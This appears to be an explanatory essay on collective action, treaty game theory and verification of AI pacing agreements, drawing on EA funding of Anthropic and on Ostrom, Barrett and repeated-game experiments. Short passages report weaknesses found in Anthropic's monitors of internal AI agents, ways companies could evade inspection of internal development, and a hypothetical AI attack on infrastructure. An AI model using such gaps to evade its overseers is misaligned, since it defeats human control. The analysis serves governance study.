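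Pace's practical reasons were that running two sites took too much staff time and that few new projects had come out of people meeting at the offices. He also named FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic among the projects that gained most from the community's resources, and didn't think they reflected the values he cared about. More newcomers seemed to want a well-paid job among pleasant people, and one person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in the research or in getting funded.

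Their messages are good evidence that well-placed people had lost confidence in the movement's approach to AI, but weaker evidence that the approach had sped AI up, since Habryka said he believed this but did not try to measure it. Closing the offices did nothing to slow the companies, and it took a public good away from everyone who worked there, including researchers who shared Habryka's worries.

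### Racing safely or stopping

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, wrote that people in AI safety had split into two camps. One camp thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first, and safely. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. Members of both camps had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American developers to sign a 2025 statement against racing to superintelligence, but none did.

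A member of the EA Forum said that most of effective altruism, or at least most of its money and influence, belonged to the camp that wanted to race safely. Another member cited a poll in which 39 forum users voted. Of these, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold was reached. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American company. The first member replied that no large donor had voted. The poll suggests that the movement's members may be warier of the companies than its funders are, though 39 self-selected voters can't establish what tens of thousands of people think.

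Tegmark also knew of someone at a leading company who would have signed but feared the effect on their career. He invited employees to tell him privately that they would sign if a certain number of colleagues, such as five or ten, did too. This arrangement, called an assurance contract, suits the problem because a company can punish one dissenter more easily than ten.

### The unilateralist's curse

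A risky project needs only one willing backer. Suppose five funders independently assess a project that would do harm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one funds it is 41 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody has to be selfish or careless for it to happen, because the most optimistic funder's judgement determines whether the project goes ahead.

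The opposite problem arises when every funder leaves a good charity to someone else. Suppose each of five funders values the charity's work at 10 and would have to give up something worth 6 to pay for it. As in the game of chicken, each would pay if nobody else were going to. If all five choose at random, with the odds that make paying and not paying equally attractive, each pays only 12 per cent of the time and the charity gets nothing 53 per cent of the time.

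| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that nobody funds the good charity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 2 | 19 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 10 | 65 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 20 | 88 per cent | 58 per cent |

More funders make both problems worse, but the remedies differ. Someone has to accept responsibility for the charity, whereas a funder who likes the harmful project has to hold back after learning that others have refused. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as harmful, and each funder judges it correctly nine times in ten. If one funder likes it and the other four don't, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful. Requiring three of the five to approve, instead of one, would cut the chance of funding a harmful project from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent.

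These figures assume that funders make their mistakes independently. Funders who rely on the same advisers will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote protects them much less. In 2017, two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on AI worked for the company it was about to fund.

The unilateralist's curse can explain Anthropic's founding only if the founding was a mistake, and effective altruists disagree about whether it was. If ordinary investors would have funded the company anyway, as Tallinn believes, no agreement among effective altruists could have kept it from raising money. They could still have withheld their approval and discouraged people from working there. Tallinn concedes that investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

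### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and trading began on 19 November. The founders' revocable pledge covers 80 per cent of their shares, and they have not settled who will receive the money or when, as Canelakes reported. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds about $1.35 billion to the value of the pledge. A founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

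About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline.

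Little of this money can move yet. A lock-up prevents most shareholders from selling for up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027, unless the company's results release them earlier. For the founders it can last a year, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which they recommend gifts to charity, but no rule sets a date by which these funds must pay out. The promised sums also rise and fall with the market. The fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion on 19 November and $144 billion four days later.

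Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving should be one of the two main channels for the new money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Some of it will go to groups that study and criticise AI companies. TNW argued that this is making independent scrutiny of these companies depend on their market value.

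Charities remember that some of them had to return grants from FTX after its fraud came to light. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that charities could keep what they had already received even if Anthropic's share price collapsed, because its employees earned their shares legitimately. But charities might still have hired staff because they expected gifts that never came.

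### Whether a shareholder can press for a slowdown

Suppose a safety group receives $50 million in Anthropic shares from employees, and a slowdown would cut the share price by 20 per cent. The group would lose $10 million in a slowdown. But a campaign that raised the chance of a slowdown by only one percentage point would have an expected cost of $100,000, which a group that believes in its mission should accept.

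Donors are a bigger worry than the share price. A donor who dislikes the campaign can stop giving, and researchers who hope to work at Anthropic may soften what they write. Even if nobody changes their mind, groups that seem reasonable to donors from AI companies will grow while harsher critics stay small, if those donors mostly fund the groups they find reasonable.

The founders' pledge doesn't remove their conflict of interest. They still gain from growth through the 20 per cent they keep, and the pledge also gives them a charitable reason to want it. A slowdown that halved the offer price would take $56 billion from the causes they mean to support. Someone who would be ashamed to oppose a safety measure for personal gain might feel justified in opposing it for the sake of charity.

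Yet shareholders have called for restraint. Tallinn backed the pause letter while he owned part of Anthropic, and Amodei now argues for pacing. Both asked for limits on the whole industry, which would cost Anthropic much less than slowing down alone. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so it will bear a small cost alone. A better test of a donor's or grantee's independence is whether they would ask Anthropic for a long delay that its rivals did not match.

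The simplest remedy is for a charity to promise now to sell any Anthropic shares on the first day it is allowed to, which would limit how long the conflict of interest lasts. The charity would give up Tallinn's hedge but very little influence, since the founders control most of the votes. Transferring shares without selling them achieves less. Pollard reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The non-profit and anyone it funds can still gain from a higher share price.

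Funders can also ask people with ties to a company to stay out of decisions that affect it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosures let readers judge the grant for themselves, but did not remove anyone from the decision. Recusal is hard because the field is small, and the people who know most about Anthropic often have friends, partners or former colleagues there. Recusal also cannot help a group whose whole purpose is to scrutinise the company that pays its donors.

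A group that watches AI companies needs money from people with no stake in them. Open Philanthropy described a similar danger in 2017, when it wrote that a grantee that gets too much of its budget from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. But independent funders may give less when employees of AI companies start giving, which is when the group most needs independent money. Suppose a group needs $4 million a year and an independent funder has been paying all of it. Anthropic employees then give $3 million, so the funder pays only the remaining $1 million and spends the rest elsewhere. The group's budget is the same, but three quarters of it now comes from people who own shares in the company it watches. To prevent this, the funder would have to keep paying a fixed share, say half, and the group would have to turn down $1 million of the employees' money.

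## When repeated dealing and monitoring sustain cooperation

A funder who promises to keep paying half of a watchdog's budget could quietly stop, just as an AI company that promises to slow down could quietly speed up. Both have more reason to keep their word if they will deal with the same people again and those people can see what they do. These conditions are easiest to meet in a small group.

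### Why the size of the group matters

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act on a common interest, even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it. Social scientists had taken it for granted that they would. According to Olson, someone must either compel the members to contribute or offer a separate reward that only contributors receive, called a selective incentive. He concluded that most trade unions cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership.

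Suppose the first dollar spent on a shared good brings a group $10 of benefits, and each further dollar brings a little less. In a group of five equal members, whoever spends the first dollar gets $2 back. In a group of 100, they get 10 cents back, so nobody spends anything. Even the group of five spends too little. It would gain from every dollar that brings more than $1 in total benefits, but each member stops once the next dollar would bring less than $5, because their own share would be less than $1.

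A large group can still get the good if one member has enough at stake. If one of the 100 receives 30 per cent of the benefits, that member gains by spending until the next dollar would bring the group less than about $3.33 in benefits. The others can then pay nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Coefficient Giving resembles the large member in Olson's theory of collective action. It can fill many charities' funding gaps by itself, so smaller donors can leave the funding to it. Good Ventures tried to prevent this by splitting, which meant funding only part of a gap. Olson doubted that his theory was much use for studying philanthropic groups, and group size matters less to donors. Someone who gives to prevent malaria counts every death prevented, however many other donors there are. Such donors hold back because they have other good uses for the money.

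There were several hundred Berkeley rationalists, and none of them could create a new hub alone. But only people who live in a hub get its benefits, so people have a selective incentive to move there.

Pacing AI would require agreement among only a handful of frontier developers, and rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, as Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. However, no developer is large enough to slow the whole field alone. Pacing needs nearly every leading developer, whereas one willing donor can fund a charity. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of a review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, similarly distinguishes problems that one party can largely solve from those that need many contributors.

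Larger groups sometimes have the advantage. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray model groups that lobby against one another and find that larger groups are more effective if each member's burden rises at least as fast as the square of their effort. If the burden equals the square of the hours worked, one person working ten hours bears 100 units, while ten people working an hour each bear only 10 in total. A broad campaign for AI regulation might therefore beat a few companies, although Olson's argument implies that the companies have the advantage.

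### How much the future has to matter

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana and Ben each run an AI company and decide every quarter whether to keep to an agreed pace. Four letters stand for Ana's possible payoffs in a quarter.

| Letter | Ana | Ben | Ana's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*, the temptation | Defects | Cooperates | 5 |
| *R*, the reward | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 |
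| *P*, the punishment | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| *S*, the sucker's payoff | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |

Let *w* be the weight Ana puts on the next round. If *w* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 to her now.

Suppose Ben will cooperate until Ana defects, and then defect for ever. If she always cooperates, she gets *R* every quarter, which is worth *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. If she defects now, she gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good if

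*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs in the table, the weight must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, to sustain cooperation. If it is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14.

If each quarter has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, because someone may gain a decisive lead, the weight on the next quarter falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Cooperating is then worth about 5.5 and defecting about 5.8, so cooperation fails. Cooperation would survive if the race had no more than about a 44 per cent chance of ending each quarter. But if a company can win the decisive lead by defecting, *T* is higher, and future quarters must carry more weight for cooperation to survive.

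Cooperation is harder to sustain when both sides know when their dealings will end than when the end is uncertain. If Ana and Ben know which quarter will be the last, both will defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the first. If developers all came to expect the race to end in a particular year, an agreement between them could collapse well before then.

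So far, we have assumed that Ben notices at once when Ana defects. If he needs *k* quarters to notice, she gets *T* for *k* quarters instead of one, and *w* to the power *k* replaces *w* in the condition. The table shows *w* to the power *k* when *w* is 0.9. Cooperation requires this value to be at least 0.5.

| Quarters before Ben notices | If the race cannot end | If it has a 10 per cent chance of ending each quarter |
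|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Cooperation can hold even if Ben takes a year and a half to notice a broken agreement when the race cannot end, but only nine months when it might. Large donors can cooperate more easily because they meet again in every grant round, can read one another's published grants, and cannot win so decisively that the rounds stop. People who move city together may do so only once, but they gain little by breaking their word.

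### What people do in experiments

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made more than 157,000 choices. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for money. In most of the experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would play another round, and people played a series of these repeated games.

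The researchers compared games that met the condition above with games that didn't. They also applied a stricter test, because Ana may not be sure that Ben will cooperate even at the start. A game passes this test if Ana should cooperate when she thinks Ben is equally likely to begin by cooperating or to defect throughout. Unlike the condition above, this test depends on the sucker's payoff, and with the payoffs in Ana's table it raises the minimum weight from 0.5 to 0.6. The figures below are the percentages of people who cooperated in the first round of a game.

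| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the basic condition | 34.3 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| Meets the basic condition | 51.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Fails the stricter test | 35.6 | 16.1 | 20.3 |
| Meets the stricter test | 54.2 | 55.9 | 63.1 |

As people gained experience with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, they mostly stopped cooperating in games where cooperation could not be sustained, and only about half cooperated in games where it could. When players value future payoffs enough, the repeated game becomes an assurance game, in which cooperating is the best choice only if the other player is likely to cooperate too, and many players evidently doubted that.

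Practice also made people respond more to the chance of future rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how cooperation would change if the chance of another round rose from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent while the payoffs stayed the same. It would rise only from 49 to 62 per cent in the first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth, after more practice than AI companies will get from racing each other.

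Unreliable information reduced cooperation less than one might expect. In one experiment, each player's choice usually had a one-in-eight chance of being switched to its opposite, and the other player saw only the result. People still cooperated at least about as often as Dal Bó and Fréchette would have predicted without the errors. But in some other experiments with poor information, many people cooperated at first and few pairs were still cooperating at the end.

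In one study, people who gave away more money in a separate task were no more cooperative than others in games where self-interest could sustain cooperation, but they were more cooperative in games where it could not. If that holds outside the laboratory, effective altruists' goodwill will help most where repetition and monitoring are weakest.

### Ostrom's principles and a Swiss pasture

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who share pastures, fisheries, forests and water supplies. Many had found ways to stop one another from taking too much without selling the resource or handing it to the government. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* proposed eight "design principles" that she found consistently where such arrangements lasted, according to Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014). *Design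 principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists them as clear boundaries, contributions in proportion to benefits, a say in the rules, monitoring, graduated penalties, cheap ways to settle disputes, tolerance by the state and, for larger resources, several layers of organisation.

One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. In 1483 its residents founded an association to regulate their shared summer pasture, forests and waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to graze animals on the pasture. Under a rule of 1517, no villager could send more cows there in summer than he could feed through the winter. Villagers counted the cows as soon as the herd went up, and they also used the count to set each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official fined anyone who sent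 too many cows and kept half of the money. Families contributed work in proportion to their cattle, and all the citizens voted on the village's rules.

The winter rule worked partly because cows and hay are easy to count, whereas nobody could have measured how much grass each family's animals ate. The official also had a reason to check, because he received a share of the fines.

Five of Ostrom's principles bear most directly on donors, would-be movers and AI developers.

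| Principle | Donors | Would-be movers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Clear for large funders, not for small donors | Unclear; even the size of the Berkeley community was a guess | Fairly clear, though makers of downloadable models are close behind |
| Monitoring | Easy, because large funders publish their grants | Easy, because everyone can see who has arrived | Easy for releases, hard for internal work |
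| Graduated penalties | Informal, such as a worse reputation or less joint funding | Hardly any; even the proposed deposits were refundable | Hardly any short of racing again |
| A say in the rules | Large funders decide and small donors react | Everyone had a say, but they could not agree on a place | Companies can write their own rules, but the public has little say |
| Tolerance by the state | Yes | Yes, apart from visas | Uncertain, because of antitrust law |

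The people who wanted to leave Berkeley met some of Ostrom's principles but still stayed. Those principles help people keep an agreement, and this group had never made one.

AI developers do worst on penalties and monitoring. In the calculation above, Ben could punish Ana only by defecting forever, which would hurt him as much as her. If she went slightly over the agreed pace, he might not think it worth ending the agreement, and if she guessed this, she might go slightly over every quarter. A smaller penalty would be more credible. For example, a company that used 10 per cent more computing power than allowed might have to use 20 per cent less the next quarter. But a penalty also has to be large enough to make up for the violations nobody notices. The fine of just over 3 that deterred Ana in the one-off prisoner's dilemma would have to be over 6 if she had an even chance of escaping it.

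### What outsiders can see of AI development

Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to Törbel's cows, because the large data centres that house them need cooling equipment that satellites can see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. One program for recognising data centres found all the sites above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 100 of these chips fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

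Sales and company records reveal more than satellites do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the special memory they need.

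Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they must still find out what people do with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent checks on projects that use thousands of chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes fairly quickly, but the technical checks need much more research, and until that is done cheats could probably evade them.

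Small experiments may escape all of these. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis finding that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher, who works at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and large tests are easier to detect. Inspectors could also interview researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people are likely to matter to frontier research. Interviews would help less if AI systems did most of the research, because AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

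A promise not to release a model is easy to check, because users, researchers, journalists and rivals all examine what a company sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders have no such evidence about how a company uses its models internally. A company can use a model to write code and help design the next one before anyone outside knows the model exists. Laws in California and New York require developers to give the authorities quarterly summaries about internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law provides for independent verification. This is a serious gap for pacing, because a company could delay its releases as promised and still develop new models quickly in-house.

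Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them access to its systems. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe this test in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They want companies to disclose, among other things, how long their models work without human direction and how many changes to their training systems a human expert reviews.

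Such disclosures could also speed up the race. If a company revealed that it was moving computing power from customers to its own research, its rivals might do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. That would suit a pacing agreement, since Ben only needs to know whether Ana has kept to the limit, not what she is building.

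### Whether there is time

Törbel's villagers knew one another and had centuries to refine their rules. If someone grazed too many cows one summer, the others could fine him and the grass would probably recover. AI companies compete across the world and release new models every few months, and a company that broke an agreement might gain so much that nobody could punish it afterwards. We can therefore learn little from Ostrom's best-known cases about a race that could end suddenly.

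Distance and size alone are weaker objections. A pacing agreement might have fewer parties than Törbel had families. Ostrom also studied a much larger group in California, where cities and private companies had pumped so much water from beneath the coast that seawater was seeping in. They negotiated in a water association, but they also went to court and persuaded the legislature and voters to support a special district to replenish the supply. American AI companies could turn to courts and legislatures too, but the United States and China share neither. De Neufville concludes that government regulation, markets and self-organisation can all help with AI, but that none is enough alone.

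Governments could copy some rules from other fields. Inspectors have worked full time at American nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, although none has done so. America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Trust is harder to copy. Mongabay reported that Ostrom told journalists that people who trust others to reciprocate "will be highly cooperative", but that without trust even threats of force achieve little.

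Even a well-monitored agreement may not last. Gan models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country can advance if it secretly resumes development. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating.

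Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause worthwhile for 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the pause unworkable from the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact durations. But all the durations are far shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed. Limiting the supply of new chips should keep a pause worthwhile for longer, and the few factories that make them are easier to inspect than almost anything else in AI.

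## Agreements that no outside authority enforces

Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping to a pause on AI, but no court or government can compel the United States or China to sign a treaty or stay in it. So any treaty between them has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party finds worth keeping.

### How many parties will join

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett uses a prisoner's dilemma with many players to study how many parties such an agreement can hold. Suppose there are ten parties. A party that restrains itself gives up 10, and every party, including itself, gains 3. Restraint therefore leaves a party 7 worse off, whatever the others do, but if all ten restrain themselves, each ends up 20 better off than if none did.

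| Parties that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

An agreement among four parties holds because if one left, the other three would get −1 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. With five members, each would get 5, but any one of them could get 12 by leaving, since the other four would carry on, so the agreement shrinks back to four. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 10/3, which gives four members.

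Joining is then a game of chicken. Every party would like to be one of the six outsiders, but would rather join than see the agreement collapse.

The ten could instead agree that everyone will stop if anyone leaves. Nobody would leave if they believed this threat, but once one party had left, the other nine would get 17 each by carrying on and 0 by stopping, so they would renegotiate. Ben's threat to defect forever if Ana broke their agreement has the same flaw, since both would gain by starting again. Two parties can fix this with a milder punishment. If Ana cheats for one quarter, she can make amends by cooperating in the next while Ben defects. She gets 5 and then 0, less than the 6 she would have got by keeping her word, and Ben is willing to punish her because he gets 5 by doing so. With more parties, the punishers also harm one another. Barrett shows that with a cost of 10 and a benefit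 of 3, full cooperation is possible among at most four parties, even if they are very patient and deal with one another indefinitely.

### Narrow or shallow

Barrett's most pessimistic result is that agreements work worst where they would do the most good. In the table, the number of parties stays at ten and the cost stays at 10, but the benefit changes.

| Benefit to every party | Members | Total gain if all ten joined | Total gain achieved |
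|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 80 |
| 6 | 2 | 500 | 100 |

When the benefit is 6, two parties gain by restraining themselves even if the other eight do nothing, so a third party can safely leave the restraint to them. The agreement's total benefit is slightly larger than before, but only a fifth of what was possible.

Negotiators can get more parties to sign by asking less of them, because a small breach needs only a small punishment, which the other parties are more willing to carry out. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), Barrett describes a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties.

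The model assumes that the parties are identical, each restrains itself fully or not at all, and everyone can see what the others do. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) finds that the trade-off disappears in many cases if members can set their policies at different levels. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reports that at most three countries join in a standard version of the model, but that more may join when countries also invest in technology and can choose how long the agreement lasts. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* finds more cooperation when parties can form several overlapping coalitions instead of one.

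Five AI developers facing a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3 would do much better than ten countries, since four of the five would join the agreement. But the model leaves out the race between developers. A developer that stayed outside would benefit from the others' caution and could also take the lead, so the four might abandon the agreement sooner than the model predicts.

Barrett points out that firms can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it where the law allows them to cooperate. American developers therefore have an option that countries lack. The limits of self-enforcement apply mainly to dealings between the United States and China, and to any deal between companies that courts won't enforce because of antitrust law.

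### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Barrett's model, each act of restraint does the same amount of good. Incentives change if a catastrophe strikes only beyond some threshold. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay up to €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, each student kept what they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing everything. When the risk was 90 per cent, five groups out of ten reached the target. At 50 per cent one did, and at 10 per cent none did.

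A fair share was €20. At a risk of 10 per cent, a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 even if the group failed, so it made sense not to pay. At 90 per cent, such a student could expect to keep only €4. The five groups that failed at that risk would all have been better off reaching the target.

The students in that experiment could not discuss a plan. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players propose a target and announce what they would give, but neither was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents. In the basic version, a group that contributed fewer than 150 chips suffered a catastrophe that cost each member €15. In other versions, a spinning wheel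 set the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips) or both after the students had contributed.

| What the players knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the threshold | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the loss | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Suppose Ana's group of ten knows it needs 150 chips, and the other nine members contribute 15 each. Ana can complete the total for €6 and avoid losing €15, so she should pay if she trusts the others to. This is an assurance game. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 cuts the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to Ana, or 20 cents with the chip's ordinary benefit. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group but costs her €1, so she is better off leaving it to someone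 else, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Players were also more likely to keep their promises when they knew the threshold. In that case, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, compared with about one in five when they didn't know it.

Nobody knows at what capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, so AI developers resemble the groups that failed. The next model probably won't reach that threshold, and the company that builds it keeps the profit. Developers who would all stop if they knew where the threshold was may therefore each keep building slightly more capable models. But the experiment suggests that they can cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad the catastrophe would be.

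Better science could help even if some doubt remained. If the players had known the threshold to within 15 chips, each chip in that range would have been worth €1.05 to the person buying it, and Ana would have paid. Tests that showed more precisely when models become dangerous might do the same for AI. An accident might also lead to an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system attacks critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people, after which governments agree to restrict training.

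Coordinating on AI is harder than coordinating in the experiment in one respect. A careful developer can't undo a reckless rival's decision to cross the line, whereas a generous player could make up for a stingy one by buying extra chips.

### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

Countries have negotiated over two shared dangers to the atmosphere, with very different results. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on greenhouse gases, but the United States never ratified it and global emissions kept rising. The table draws on Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

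| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to limit emissions or production | All members, with easier limits for poor countries at first | Industrialised countries only |
| How long the limits lasted | Permanently | Five years |
| Cost of staying outside | No trade with members in the banned chemicals or products containing them | None |
| Help for poor countries | A fund that paid their costs, with $2.27 billion by July 2007 | Credits for individual projects |

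The trade ban gave countries their main incentive to join. In the ten-party example, suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 2 for every member. Once four parties have joined, a fifth gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it joins. Each later party also does better by joining, and the tenth gets 20 by joining and 9 by staying out. The ban turns the decision into an assurance game, in which joining is the better choice only if at least four others join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that this is the best that linking trade to a public good can achieve, so the parties still have to trust one another to join.

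Members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its ban on trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, because other countries believed they would. Members had their own reasons to carry out the threat, since without the ban, factories making the chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened to break the rules, members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and that was enough to get it to comply.

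Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its own consent, so it could insist on a generous one. It could also miss the target again. As suggested earlier, an AI company that uses too much computing power in one quarter could be made to use less in the next. That penalty would fail in the same way unless somebody else could enforce it, perhaps by withholding chips.

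Good design explains only part of the difference. Protecting the ozone layer cost so little relative to its benefits that rich countries would have gained even by acting alone, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the replacements. A trade ban would also have been much harder to apply to greenhouse gases, because making almost any product emits them.

AI falls somewhere in between. Restraint is expensive, as it was for climate change, but frontier developers depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, so treaty members would know what to withhold. However, the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could offer to relax the restrictions instead.

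### Pauses triggered by test results

Developers could agree on a threshold of their own where no natural one is visible. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a scheme in which they all hire the same outside auditor to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If any one model fails, all the developers pause certain work.

A company that pauses alone after failing a test falls behind its rivals, so it is tempted to choose easy tests. If its rivals have to pause too, it has less reason to cheat this way. But a false alarm at one company then stops them all. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, the chance that a false alarm stops all five is 41 per cent.

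The auditor could verify how the models it received had performed, but would need much more access to know whether a company had held back a stronger model or had stopped work. Foreign developers and makers of downloadable models could refuse to sign. Because people chose the threshold, crossing it does not in itself cause a catastrophe, and a company that considers the test too strict still gains by carrying on.

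Antitrust law is another obstacle, because a court might treat the scheme as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Companies that paused because a law required it would be safe from that charge. They would also need to trust one another less, if the government were willing to enforce the law against all of them.

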